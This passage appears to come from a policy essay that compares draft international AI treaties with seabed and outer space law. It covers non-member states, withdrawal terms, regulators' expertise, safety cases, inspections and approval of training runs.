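The Metals Company's application to the United States is strong evidence that one large non-party can offer companies a way around a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty avoided this problem because both leading space powers joined at the start. Scholefield and colleagues accept that their proposed AI treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined.

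AI treaty members would have a stronger tool against smaller states that stay out than the seabed regime has. MIRI notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and that TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. The states that control these companies could deny chips to a country that refused to join. Import bans would be harder to apply than they are to seabed minerals, because customs officers can recognize a cargo of nodules but can't tell whether a car was designed with uncertified AI.

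Members can also leave. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have accepted a compute limit and that no member can shut down another's training. He concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond if an outsider started building a data centre large enough to catch up.

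The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal and makes a departing state give up its large chip clusters. This would make leaving less attractive, but a government afraid of being overtaken might refuse to join on those terms. It might also join and then ignore them, as North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize that withdrawal.

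As a last resort, both drafts would allow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, including those in non-member states. The threat might deter a weak country, but attacking facilities in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is a poor substitute for their consent.

### Supervisors who know less than the companies

Few people know how to build a frontier model. The notes to the draft treaty cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop one. Governments would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

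All of the ISA's contractors sent it denials, which is strong evidence of what happens when a supervisor depends on companies' own answers. The denials are only moderate evidence about expertise, because the ISA mainly struggled to find out what the contractors had done. Satellites and infrared imaging can help governments find data centres, much as trackers find unregistered satellites, but they cannot show what a model inside can do.

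A regulator can be less skilled than a developer if the developer has to show that its model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe "safety cases", in which a developer identifies the hazards and presents evidence that the risks stay below a set limit. The regulator then has to find weaknesses in the developer's argument, which takes expertise but is easier than building the model. However, developers have a conflict of interest when they design tests of their own products.

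Scholefield and colleagues therefore want public institutes with deep access to the models to run the most sensitive tests. They also discuss regional institutes for countries that lack the money or staff for their own. A state in Nauru's position would benefit from such an institute, as long as the institute's budget did not depend on the company.

### What an international body would change

An international certifier would examine the government, but neither space nor seabed law has one. NORI held its ISA contract for about four years before Nauru passed a statute. A body like the IAIO could have withheld certification until the law existed. Poor enforcement would be harder to detect, because a government can have good rules and complete records but rarely inspect companies.

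An international inspector would examine the company, which Scholefield and colleagues think could reduce suspicion between states. This matters if each state thinks the other's regulator is protecting its own developers. Under the draft treaty published with the book, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but would have a say in who they were. A right of inspection achieves little, however, if the international body relies mainly on companies' own reports, as the ISA does.

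Inspectors would also need better tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan by Belfield that includes an agreement on secure chips and an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The paper finds that this and other international proposals depend on technology that is not ready for such use, including chips that measure their own computing and ways to verify training without exposing secrets.

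Governments may resist inspections for the same reason. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that close monitoring could reveal sensitive information and suggests that states instead build their own AI agents to refuse actions that would break a chosen treaty. The proposal does not cover agents that companies deploy, but a state could make the same design a licence condition. Someone would still have to check that the company had built its agents that way and that they behaved as promised.

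An agency that approved individual training runs would take part of the decision away from the home state. Much would depend on what happened when the agency could not decide. In the book's draft treaty, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. A missed deadline has the same effect for an ISA exploration plan. Under MIRI's agreement, either American or Chinese inspectors could block a run by withholding their consent. This veto would stop a government from approving its own companies' runs without scrutiny, but it would also let each government block the other's companies for commercial reasons.

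The agency would also have to keep its rules current. Both AI drafts could avoid delays like the ISA's because they let the agency's head change urgent technical limits for 30 days before member governments must approve the changes. That power would be useful only after the leading AI states had joined. A certifier could start earlier with a few willing states, but without the United States or China it would have little influence over the companies that train the most capable models.
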